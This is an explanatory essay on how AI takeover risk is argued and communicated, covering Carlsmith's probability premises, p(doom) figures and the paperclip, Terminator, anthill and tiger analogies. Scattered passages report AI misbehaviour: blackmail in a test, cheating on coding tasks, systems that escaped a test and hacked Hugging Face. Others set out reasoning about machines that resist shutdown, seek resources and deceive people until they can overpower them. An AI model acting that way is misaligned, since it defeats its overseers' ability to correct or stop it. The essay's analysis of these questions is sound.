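A scenario needs some detail to be useful. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation can be more useful than one of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. Similarly, the prediction that "something may go wrong with AI" is almost certain to be right, but it is too vague to help people prepare.

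### A story chosen because it was easy to write

In 2025 Yudkowsky published a detailed scenario of his own in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares. The book argues its case in the first part and later tells a story about a fictional AI called Sable. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose the setup because it was "plausible and easy to write". They agree that every detail is an opportunity to be wrong, and say they can't predict the order of future breakthroughs any more than the exact weather a month from now. They started the story as soon as possible, although they are unsure whether anything like it will happen soon. Starting later would have meant inventing years of new technology, which would have made the story less plausible and distracted the reader.

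Yudkowsky and Soares also left out of their story the oddities they expect of the real future. Most people in 1925 had never driven a car, listened to the radio or seen a refrigerator, and anyone who tried to tell them about social media and obesity would first have had to change their whole picture of the world. A truthful account of our own future might sound just as strange. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They acknowledge that where credibility and accuracy conflicted, they chose credibility for the story and relied on the first part of the book to make the argument.

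They would have liked to write ten or a hundred stories to show how many paths end in ruin. They sketch three other ways the story could begin. In one, a breakthrough in long-term memory or learning makes AI far more capable. In another, progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. In the third, there is no breakthrough, and AI spreads slowly through the economy until it can push people aside.

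A hundred stories would help answer the objection that Sable's particular path is unlikely. They would do much less to show that most paths end badly, since the same two people would have chosen them all, and an optimist could write a hundred that end well. Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to try, but say that in their experience, optimistic stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The two sides disagree about what is realistic, so they would have to return to the arguments to judge each other's stories.

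### Leaving out the method

The other way to avoid burdensome details is to predict the result without saying how it will come about. Yudkowsky defended this kind of prediction in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He could not guess the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, but he could predict that Kasparov would beat an ordinary grandmaster. Likewise, a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of the turns but can be confident of arriving. Such predictions are informative because they rule out some outcomes, such as Kasparov losing or the visitor ending up at the harbour.

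The visitor does have to know that the friend wants to get to the airport, plans well enough to do it and knows the city. Chess federations measure ability by calculating ratings from past results. Under the usual formula, a player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) of the available points. A player rated 400 points lower can expect about 9%, and we can calculate this without predicting any moves.

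*AI can win a conflict against us* compares such a conflict to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen. You cannot predict how he will beat you, because if you could, you would be as good as he is. The explainer adds that humans would defeat the world's chimpanzees even if the chimpanzees matched us in number and all joined forces. Stuart Russell made a slightly different point when he said that chimpanzees could not list the ways humans might wipe them out. Their failure to think of a method would be poor evidence that they were safe. In the same interview, carried by Prothom Alo, he also gave a specific example, suggesting that an AI might remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

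Critics object that these comparisons assume what is in question. We know that Kasparov wants to win and usually does, but the argument is supposed to establish that a superintelligence would have goals that conflict with ours and could achieve them against our resistance. The chimpanzee comparison has the same problem. Humans have long been able to exterminate chimpanzees and have not done so, although we have endangered them by hunting them and clearing their forests. Chimpanzees also had no part in designing us. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book, criticizes it more broadly for supporting an extraordinary claim with "a daisy chain of thought experiments" and unexamined premises instead of extraordinary evidence.

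Chess players also start with equal forces, whereas an AI would start with very little and people would control the power stations and the armies. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* describes an experiment on how far skill can make up for a handicap, and one commenter there remarked that it is hard to outthink a missile on its way to your server farm. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* offers a partial answer. Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human, still misjudges some positions, so an AI need not be better than people at everything to defeat them. That is true, but it doesn't show how much skill is worth against a large advantage in force.

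The founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, give the fullest version of the objection that the claim cannot be tested. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that a theory which makes predictions about future superintelligences but none about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". They object mainly to the claim about goals. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could be generous or could be plotting to poison everyone, they write, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one. They think Yudkowsky and Soares treat the friendly behaviour of today's AI systems with the same unreasonable suspicion.

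Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from existing systems, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test and one that regularly cheated on coding tasks. They say their theory of alien drives predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human, and so fit a theory of human-like drives better. The exchange would be more informative if both sides had written down their predictions beforehand.

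A believer can fairly reply that a claim may be true even if it is hard to test in advance. But Carlsen's past games support a prediction about him, and a believer needs some other evidence in their place. Without it, great confidence that either AI or people would win would be hard to justify.

Barnett and colleagues expect evidence to build up as AI passes through intermediate levels of power, where people can observe failures and correct them. They compare systems at these levels to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot take over the world either. Yudkowsky and Soares think that what engineers learn from weaker systems may not work on the first one strong enough to take over, and that nobody will get a second attempt.

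## Do formal arguments and probabilities make the risk more believable?

In the spring of 2023, two well-known academics asked people who fear an AI catastrophe for something more formal than essays and analogies. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, wanted a mathematical model published in a scientific journal. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, wanted an argument with numbered premises and a conclusion.

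### What Cowen and Chalmers wanted

In *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself*, Cowen (2023) asked GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper that uses a formal model to show that the risk is high. It could not name one, and neither could the people he had asked, one of whom replied "zero". Cowen thought such a paper would make the idea much more credible to scientists and to himself. He also thought referees would offer different criticism from online forums, so he suggested posting even a rejected paper with the referees' reports. He argued that if the chance of extinction were 99%, or even 30%, somebody should be able to model how the pieces fit together. He conceded that the lack of a model did not prove the warnings wrong.

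Tyler Cowen said on a podcast that with Covid and climate change, people can look at a model, decide whether they like its assumptions and test it against data. One commenter on *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a forum post that quotes the podcast, objected that nobody knows which paths the technology will take or what an advanced AI would want, so any model would give only the appearance of knowledge. Another had built a small model in which AI systems become better aligned at first, until their skill at deception overtakes people's ability to supervise them. According to its builder, Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence.

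Cowen's reaction suggests that equations alone would not have satisfied him. Climate models are credible partly because scientists can check them against decades of temperature records, but there are no past AI catastrophes to check a model against. A model of AI catastrophe would also have to predict what companies and governments will do, which climate scientists don't try to derive from physics. Still, a model can be useful before anyone can test it, because its author has to state the assumptions.

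Cowen also thinks people worried about AI are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state over an uncertain risk, according to the podcast description he reprinted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). A published model might not have settled this objection either. He does not doubt that AI will be powerful. The Cato Institute lists him among the signatories of a later statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.

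Chalmers made his request on Twitter, where he wrote that he could see plenty of relevant considerations but "no clear central chain of reasoning". Erhardt (2023), in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, thought that Chalmers and Eliezer Yudkowsky had partly talked past each other, because Chalmers kept asking how the considerations fitted together and Yudkowsky kept pointing him to lists of them.

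Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that there was no such chain. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, he explains that people come to expect disaster by weighing many separate pieces of evidence, and that different pieces persuade different people. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work.) He then wrote out five premises anyway, so that readers could say which ones they wanted to argue about. His answer is honest, but a sceptic who refutes one of the five premises may be told that the real reasons were elsewhere.

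Erhardt's own version shows what Chalmers stood to gain. Like MIRI's case, it starts from the claim that most possible goals would bring an AI into conflict with people. Developers give an AI its goals through gradient descent, a training method that adjusts the system in small steps towards better scores. Erhardt holds that this method is unreliable, so the AI will most likely end up with a hostile goal. Setting out the steps makes it easy to see a gap, which is that an unreliable process is not necessarily a random one. A poor darts player misses the bullseye but hits the board far more often than the ceiling. Believers such as Bensinger reply that human values are so fragile that a near miss could also ruin the future. That may be right, but it is a further premise that needs its own support.

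### Carlsmith's six premises

Two years before Chalmers asked, Joseph Carlsmith had written an argument with premises, a conclusion and a probability for each step. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI will cause an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of what humanity's future could have been. Carlsmith was then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, and has since moved to Anthropic (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

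The table puts Carlsmith's premises in plain words. Each probability is the chance that a premise is true if all the earlier ones are, and the third column shows the running product. The last column comes from superforecasters who studied the report for Good Judgment, a forecasting company. Carlsmith published their figures in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

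| By 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can afford to build AI that beats the best people at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power over people would gain it | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. Building a version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that will but still looks worth using | 40% | 21% | 58% |
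| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps gives about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios in which one of the premises is false. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, but he didn't publish new figures for the steps.

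He gives reasons for each number. On the third premise, he thinks developers may be able to train away most of the power-seeking they can observe, and that lawsuits and regulation will discourage them from releasing systems that might be unsafe. But an AI might pretend to be safe, or be so profitable that somebody uses it anyway. On the fourth, he expects smaller accidents to give some warning, but doubts that every company and country will heed it. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than humans losing control.

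Readers can put in their own numbers. Someone who now considers the first two premises settled and sets both at 100% gets a total of about 10%. Changing the third and fifth premises, which Carlsmith sets at 40% each, can move the total further. Doubling both to 80% raises his original total to about 21%, and halving both to 20% lowers it to about 1.3%. Two people could therefore agree on the other four premises and still reach totals that differ by a factor of 16. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

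His reviewers were much further apart. Twelve of them gave overall estimates, ranging from 0.00002% (one in five million) from the philosopher David Thorstad to more than 77% from Nate Soares of MIRI. Half of the twelve fell between 0.5% and 12%. On the third premise alone, Thorstad's estimate was 0.1% and Daniel Kokotajlo's was 75%. All twelve had answered questions about the same report, so a careful formal argument doesn't make its readers agree.

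A formal argument can still show people where they disagree. The superforecasters thought the first three premises were more likely than Carlsmith did. Their overall figure was lower, at 1%, because they expected people to contain the trouble once it started. An advocate who showed them more examples of misbehaving AI would mostly be arguing for something they already found likely. They were also much less sure than Carlsmith that losing power to AI would ruin humanity's future, which he regards as largely an ethical question. Their written arguments didn't change his mind much, but he says he became somewhat more doubtful of his own view.

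For the general public the report has two drawbacks. It is hard to follow, because it runs to about 50 pages and uses phrases such as "practically PS-misaligned APS systems", which roughly means capable, planning AI that would in practice seek power because its goals are wrong. It also leaves the question so many people asked in September 2026, how exactly AI would do it, mostly inside premise 5. Carlsmith lists hacking, money, hired or deceived human helpers, automated factories and weapons, but only as an illustration, and he admits that it sounds like science fiction. Somebody who sees only the six premises would find a figure of 40% for premise 5 but no explanation of how AI would do it.

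### Do more steps make the answer too low?

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead people in a way that favours sceptics. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver about Donald Trump, who went on to win the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive to win it and gave him about a 2% chance.

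Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's three reasons why such estimates come out too low:

1. People don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. A Trump who had already won several contests would have been a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in 2015.
2. They overlook other routes to the same result.
3. They like to give moderate probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can push the answer towards zero.

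Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, applied this to the report. A person who wants to look reasonably unsure will give each step a probability near 50%. Multiplying six such steps gives 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, and multiplying three gives 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it came largely from how the argument was divided into steps. His own probabilities for a three-step version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he quickly tried all six steps, he got 69%.

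He reversed the argument to show how much the result depends on which outcome requires every step to go its way. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take safety seriously and are good at it. Somebody might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. None of these estimates seems pessimistic, but multiplied together they give only a 22.5% chance of survival.

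Carlsmith replied that this version assumes survival needs all three, when people might well survive with two. He thinks some claims do have several parts, and that multiplying their probabilities is then correct, as with a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. The skill is in splitting an argument where its real uncertainties lie, and he considers three steps close to the minimum for AI: it arrives, making it safe is hard, and people fail. His own three-step version also comes to about 5%. Using fewer steps could hide that several things have to go wrong.

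Yudkowsky had accused Kaufman of the fallacy over an estimate about freezing bodies for later revival, but Kaufman defends the method more generally. Businesses use it to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and he says they do much better this way than by guessing the final figure. They can also compare each step with what customers did, which nobody can do for superintelligence.

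Yudkowsky's first reason has some force against Carlsmith's fifth premise. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, despite everybody's interest in preventing it, we would have learned that our defences were worse than we thought. Carlsmith told Soares that he had been considering a change to that premise for this reason. There are also hints that multiplication lowered other people's answers. Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers, was surprised that his steps came to only 0.4%, because he would have guessed a couple of per cent. The superforecasters' typical answers to the six questions multiply to about 0.2%, but asked for the overall probability, they said 1%. (Medians don't have to multiply neatly, so some of this gap may mean nothing.)

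None of this shows whether 1%, 5% or 77% is nearest the truth. A fair presentation would give three estimates, one based on the steps to catastrophe, one based on the steps to survival and one made directly, so that readers can see how much they differ.

### A number that everyone can quote

Millions of people have seen a p(doom), far more than will ever read Carlsmith's report. The term, borrowed from the notation for probability, means a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People usually state the estimate without giving premises for it. Examples that Scribner collected for Axios in September 2026 include 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, about 20% from Elon Musk, and between 10% and 25% from Dario Amodei. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who now runs AMI Labs, called every such figure a wild guess but thought doom much less likely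 than a nuclear holocaust.

These people are estimating different outcomes, with different deadlines and conditions. Scribner notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or a loss of human control over society. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" is for the death of all humans within ten years. Carlsmith's "more than 10%" is for a catastrophe by 2070 that might leave people alive but powerless. MIRI's 90% applies only if governments fail to act. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) nevertheless treated Hubinger's figure, Amodei's range and Yudkowsky's near-certainty as different numbers "on the same claim". Readers who see a p(doom) in a headline are even less likely to notice the differences.

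Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure for the risk is often quoted, told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" from gut feeling. The next month he told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but that 10% did not seem unreasonable. These statements are consistent, since a guess can be reasonable. But because Hinton is a Nobel laureate, people may give his figure more weight than he does.

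Hussein Abbass called such percentages unscientific, but in the same AFP report, carried by Prothom Alo, he also urged governments to regulate AI in a way that could keep up with its development. He said the situation was still controllable.

Josh Marshall, founder of the American political site Talking Points Memo, compared the talk of percentages to a late-night dorm argument, with each insider adopting a number as a kind of identity ("I'm an under 10% guy"). He connected the habit to venture capital, where investors fund ten wild plans in the hope that one will pay off. He also complained that most of the people giving these numbers know very little about the fields where they expect the catastrophe to start. Marshall did not deny that extinction might be a real risk, but he worried that it makes every smaller danger look trivial. He would rather ask what happens if a rogue AI takes over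 the electrical grid of the Pacific Northwest and locks everyone else out. People can picture that and ask engineers how likely it is.

His point about expertise is a good one, because a person who builds language models has no special knowledge of viruses or power stations. But it also counts against confident low numbers, and using words instead of numbers would hide the ignorance without removing it. Jacob Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill us all. LeCun and Yampolskiy could both accept that sentence without changing their minds, because "could" covers a chance of one in five million as well as a chance of 77%. A government would presumably respond differently to those two chances.

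The main defence of rough numbers is that they are easier to dispute than vague words. Open Philanthropy told Carlsmith's reviewers, in its *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that even a loose probability is better than words like "plausible" or "significant risk". Carlsmith wanted his figures to make disagreement more productive, and asked readers to hold them very lightly. Readers can do both because he sets out the six premises behind his estimate. With a lone p(doom), they can only disagree with the person who gave it. A speaker who gives one should at least say what would happen, by when and under what conditions, and admit that the number is a judgement rather than a measurement.

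### Equations, ranges and trust

Formal language may also make a claim more believable than it should be. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two real abstracts, one in anthropology and one in sociology. He had added a sentence to one of them, chosen at random, with an equation that came from an unrelated paper and made no sense in context. Among participants with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, 62% rated the abstract with the equation higher. The figure was 46% among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, so the equation did not improve ratings among the people best able to judge it.

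The experiment was small and was not about AI. Its participants were also better educated than most newspaper readers, who may find an equation off-putting instead of impressive. But it is a reason to be suspicious when a formula makes a warning or a reassurance sound more scientific. An estimate made by multiplying six guesses is itself a guess, whether it comes to 5% or 0.00002%.

Many speakers worry about the opposite problem, that admitting uncertainty will make the audience trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in all, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment, migration or global warming. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others read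 in words that the true value might be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

On this evidence, Carlsmith would lose little credibility by writing "about 5%, but it could be 1% or 40%", and giving that range would be better than saying he is very unsure. The comparison is imperfect because the experiments used measured figures, mostly with narrow ranges. People who hear that unemployment is between 3.7% and 4.1% can assume that somebody measured it. Nobody can measure p(doom) that way, and a range as wide as Carlsmith's may mainly persuade people that nobody knows the probability.

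## Do paperclips, Terminators and other simple pictures explain the risk or discredit it?

The paperclip maximizer can be described in a sentence, while Joseph Carlsmith needed about 50 pages to set out his argument. People remember and repeat the paperclip example, unlike Carlsmith's phrase "practically PS-misaligned APS systems". But many critics cite the example as the reason they don't take the risk seriously.

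### What the paperclips were for

The paperclip machine appears in a short paper by Bostrom (2003), *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he described as "a cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas". He mentions paperclips twice, first to argue that an artificial mind need not have human motives. A superintelligence might serve people with no wish to rebel, he writes, or its only goal might be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal. In the second example, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, and it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

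The story isolates two ideas. One is that intelligence does not guarantee humane goals, which philosophers of AI call the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might well be better than people at moral reasoning, but a machine could work out what is right and still be built to pursue something else. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry on the idea, explains that nobody is likely to build such a machine and that making paperclips stirs little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning a war. The example suits this point because readers don't get distracted by whether the goal justifies the harm.

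The other idea is that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Suppose a machine makes a million paperclips a day and has 100 days left to run. Switching it off now would mean 100 million fewer paperclips, so it would make more paperclips by preventing the shutdown, as long as doing so reduced its output by less than that. A second factory would double the output. The same reasoning applies to a machine that makes postage stamps or doses of vaccine, and it doesn't require any fear of death. If the engineers offered to replace the machine with one that had the same goal and worked twice as fast, it would have a reason to accept being switched off, because more paperclips would be made.

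Bostrom applied similar reasoning to changes of goal. If you want something, and changing what you want would make it less likely to happen, you have a reason not to change. This worried him, but it also reassured him, because a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly. People who know only his paperclip example may be surprised that he ended the paper by concluding that the way to minimize the overall risk was probably to build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care.

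### The missing steps

The popular version of the story has a capable machine with a bad goal, but it doesn't explain how the machine got that goal or the power to act on it.

In Bostrom's paper, programmers design the goal. His argument that a machine would protect its goal applies to a machine with a single, clearly defined top goal, which is how he recommended building superintelligence. Developers instead train today's leading systems, and training can leave a system with a goal that nobody chose, as it did with the agent that ignored the coin. Somebody who has heard only about the paperclips will probably think that the danger is a careless order and the solution is more careful wording. This misunderstanding is common enough that LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, renamed its entry on the idea "squiggle maximizer". According to the entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky had meant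 an AI that was given some other goal but whose internal workings led it to one that looks meaningless to us.

The machine's power gets even less attention. Bostrom gave reasons for expecting it. He thought that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, that a superintelligence could invent weapons capable of disarming a nuclear power, and that one confined to an isolated computer might talk its keepers into releasing it. Each of these claims is open to dispute, but most retellings leave them out, so readers don't learn how the machine could become powerful enough to convert the planet.

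The ending has also become more gruesome. In the 2003 paper, the machine builds factories, and Bostrom doesn't mention human bodies. In the version the Hindustan Times published in September 2026, the machine might turn all matter on Earth into paperclips, "humans included".

### A forecast, a joke or a stupid machine

That explainer, by Sam Schechner, correctly called the paperclips a thought experiment. But it discussed them under the question of how losing control could lead to extinction, just after a secret bioweapon and a nuclear war. Its subheading also warned of extinction "even if all the bots want to do is make paper clips". A hurried reader could easily conclude that researchers expect this to happen.

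Toby Walsh assessed the paperclip machine as a forecast when he ranked his five scenarios for CNA. He objected that planning permission, courts and protesters would stop it, and that the story confuses intelligence with power. This is a good objection to the story as people usually tell it, because a factory that covers a county needs land, steel and electricity, and people would notice it being built. A believer can answer that a clever machine would foresee the protests and behave well until nobody could stop it. That may be so, but the story then depends on a machine that deceives people for a long time and later overpowers them, and a reader may fairly ask for evidence of both. The machine might also have human help, since owners who were making a fortune from it might have their lawyers apply for the planning permission.

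Walsh's objection doesn't refute either of Bostrom's ideas, because a machine that lost its case in court would still have a worthless goal and a reason to want more land.

Other people have taken the story as a joke, or at least noticed that it sounds like one. Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, a reprint of an Economist article, says the scenario "does not sound terribly frightening" and seems silly, then explains its serious point. In 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz turned the story into *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player acts as the machine. Players start by making paperclips one click at a time and eventually use up the universe. They may learn more from the game than from an essay about why a machine with a harmless goal would seek ever more resources, because they come to want the resources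 themselves.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that such stories require engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it. He said they also require a machine that is clever enough to take over but too stupid to understand what its owner meant.

The usual reply is that a machine can understand an instruction without caring about it. A tax lawyer who finds a loophole knows what the legislature intended. Still, Pinker is right about the story in which a machine destroys the world by taking an order too literally. It seems less plausible than it did in 2003, because current language models usually understand what people mean by an ordinary request. The foolish engineers in his argument have become more plausible, since the OpenAI systems that broke into Hugging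 Face in July had escaped from a test.

### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the AI scenario *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that such debates are a spectator sport. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", and his first example was the paperclip maximizer "that consumes our bodies as raw materials".

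The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* that Pinker thinks such scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. That is a fair criticism of many films, but Bostrom's machine takes control only because control leads to more paperclips. In a note, the site added that the scenario also assumes a system that pursues a single goal madly. This seems a better objection than Pinker's, because a machine that also had the goal of obeying the law would not seize other people's property to make more paperclips. Bostrom conceded that his argument about protecting a goal need not apply to humans, whose many drives compete, and it is unclear how far trained AI systems resemble us in this.

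In his letter, Pinker also accused believers of treating intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to dull people, clever people and finally an all-knowing machine. He argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied in his own open letter that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still and will at some point surpass people. He cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering.

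Alexander also compared Pinker's argument to a 2017 joke paper in which Ben Garfinkel and several colleagues argued that machines can never be larger than humans, because size has no single meaning. A snake, for instance, is very long but only a few inches tall. Alexander pointed out that a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

The cruise ship comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that "more intelligent than people" is meaningless. It is less helpful on power, since a cruise ship is much bigger than its captain and still goes where the captain steers it. Extra intelligence may also bring diminishing returns. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, recalls that his article on this idea started an earlier discussion with Pinker. If he is right, a machine could be far more intelligent than we are but only somewhat better at getting its way.

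Alexander's criticism of Pinker's record was stronger. He quoted doubts about further AI progress that Pinker had expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and later models exceeded Pinker's expectations each time. According to IT之家, Pinker has acknowledged that he underestimated language models and did not expect companies to release them so recklessly. This is a reason to distrust anyone who says that AI is about to stop improving, but it doesn't tell us what goals a more capable AI would have.

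Alexander and Pinker also disagree about the steps that the paperclip story leaves out. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire by Robbins (2026) in the novelist's voice, Alexander believes that a machine can have goals its builders never intended and that people will hand power over to it. Pinker thinks people are protected because the machine depends on chips and electricity that they produce. Robbins's Rand complains that the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they are quarrelling about. Someone who knew only the paperclip story would not learn from it that the quarrel is partly about who controls the electricity.

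A more sober picture probably would not have won Pinker over. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a much longer reply published in November, begins with a passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. After about three months it finds people "too much of an impediment" and kills them. This is very close to Bostrom's story without the paperclips, and Pinker finds it no more believable. Filling in the missing steps may not satisfy him either. In remarks that Tyler Cowen reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people worried about AI build long chains of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". With a reader like Pinker, it is probably better to include the steps and sound speculative than to leave them out and sound silly, because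 he can then say which assumption he doubts.

### Terminators, anthills and tigers

Three other pictures are common, and each has its own way of misleading people.

| Picture | What it gets across | False belief it can plant |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | A very clever machine can have a worthless goal and do harm without malice | The danger is a badly worded order and a machine too stupid to notice |
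| The Terminator | A machine may fight the people who made it | AI will hate us, it will come as armed robots, and we will have a fair chance of winning |
| Building over an anthill | The powerful can destroy the weak without hating them | AI is bound to have as much power over us as builders have over ants |
| Raising a tiger cub | Something harmless today may be dangerous when it is stronger | AI has a predator's instincts and grows up by itself |

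The Terminator's main advantage is that people already know it. In the second film, Skynet, the military AI, attacks after its operators panic and try to switch it off, and an AI's resistance to being switched off is also one of the ideas behind the paperclips. But most people remember a metal skeleton with red eyes. Schechner began his explainer's account of the risk by saying that so-called doomers don't usually expect the films to come true, so he evidently thought many readers would assume they did.

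Sceptics also use the films to explain why people worry about AI. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction, and compares it to aliens landing tomorrow. But the origin of a fear doesn't tell us whether it is justified, and the comparison ignores the billions of dollars companies are spending to build AI. Mounk mentions the stranger possibility that AI systems might learn from science fiction in their training data how an AI is supposed to behave. Even so, a speaker who brings up the Terminator makes it easier for listeners to agree with Kaplan.

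In the anthill analogy, AI destroys humanity without hating it, much as a construction crew building a skyscraper might find an anthill on the site, kick it over and carry on. A columnist retells it in The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, after asking an AI system how AI could plausibly cause human extinction. He grew up with nuclear drills at school and has since heard many predictions of the end of the world, but he found some of the AI's ideas "scarily plausible".

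Yet the anthill is a poor picture of extinction, because builders destroy many anthills without wiping out ants. The comparison explains how an indifferent superintelligence might ruin a city that was in its way, but not why it would kill everyone everywhere, and most of September's answers fell short on the same point. Ants also didn't design the builders and can't cut off the bulldozer's fuel. The columnist goes on to imagine an AI that is told to stop war and does so by killing everyone. That AI isn't indifferent to people, since its whole task concerns them, so he presents two different dangers as one.

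Geoffrey Hinton told CBS News in 2025 that we are like somebody with a very cute tiger cub, who ought to worry unless they can be sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. Unlike the other pictures, this one shows a danger that develops over time, so it is a useful reply to people who feel safe because the chatbot on their phone has never hurt anyone. However, we know what tiger cubs turn into because we have seen adult tigers, and nobody has seen a superintelligence. An optimist could tell the same story about a puppy, so choosing a tiger assumes an answer to the question the two sides are arguing about. The comparison also leaves out human decisions, since a cub grows as long as somebody feeds it, whereas every more powerful AI system exists because a company decided to build it.

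Columnists and professional critics are unusual readers, so their reactions are weak evidence of how the public takes any of these pictures. Experiments with metaphors on other subjects give mixed results. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that people who read a short report calling crime in an invented city a "beast" were more likely to propose tougher policing than those whose report called it a "virus". Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers ran similar experiments in 2014 and found no effect. Both teams measured which policies people preferred, not whether they understood the problem better, so a writer choosing between ants and tigers has little evidence to guide the choice. Researchers have also tested language that describes AI as human-like, which is closer to the subject but doesn't test these pictures.

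### When a cartoon is fair

A cartoon is fair if the speaker says that it is one, uses it to make a single point and goes straight on to the steps it leaves out. Bostrom did call his paper cartoonish, but the label stayed behind when the paperclips became famous. A speaker could restore it like this:

"Nobody expects a paperclip machine. I mention it only to show that something can be extremely clever and still have a worthless goal. Real AI systems get their goals from training, and developers can't yet reliably check what those goals are. How much harm a bad goal could cause depends on what the system is able to do, so we also have to ask what people will connect it to and whether they could still switch it off."

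This explanation takes about half a minute and gives a sceptic something more useful to object to than the paperclips. Walsh could say that courts and planning officers will limit what the machine can do, and Pinker could say that people will keep control of the electricity.

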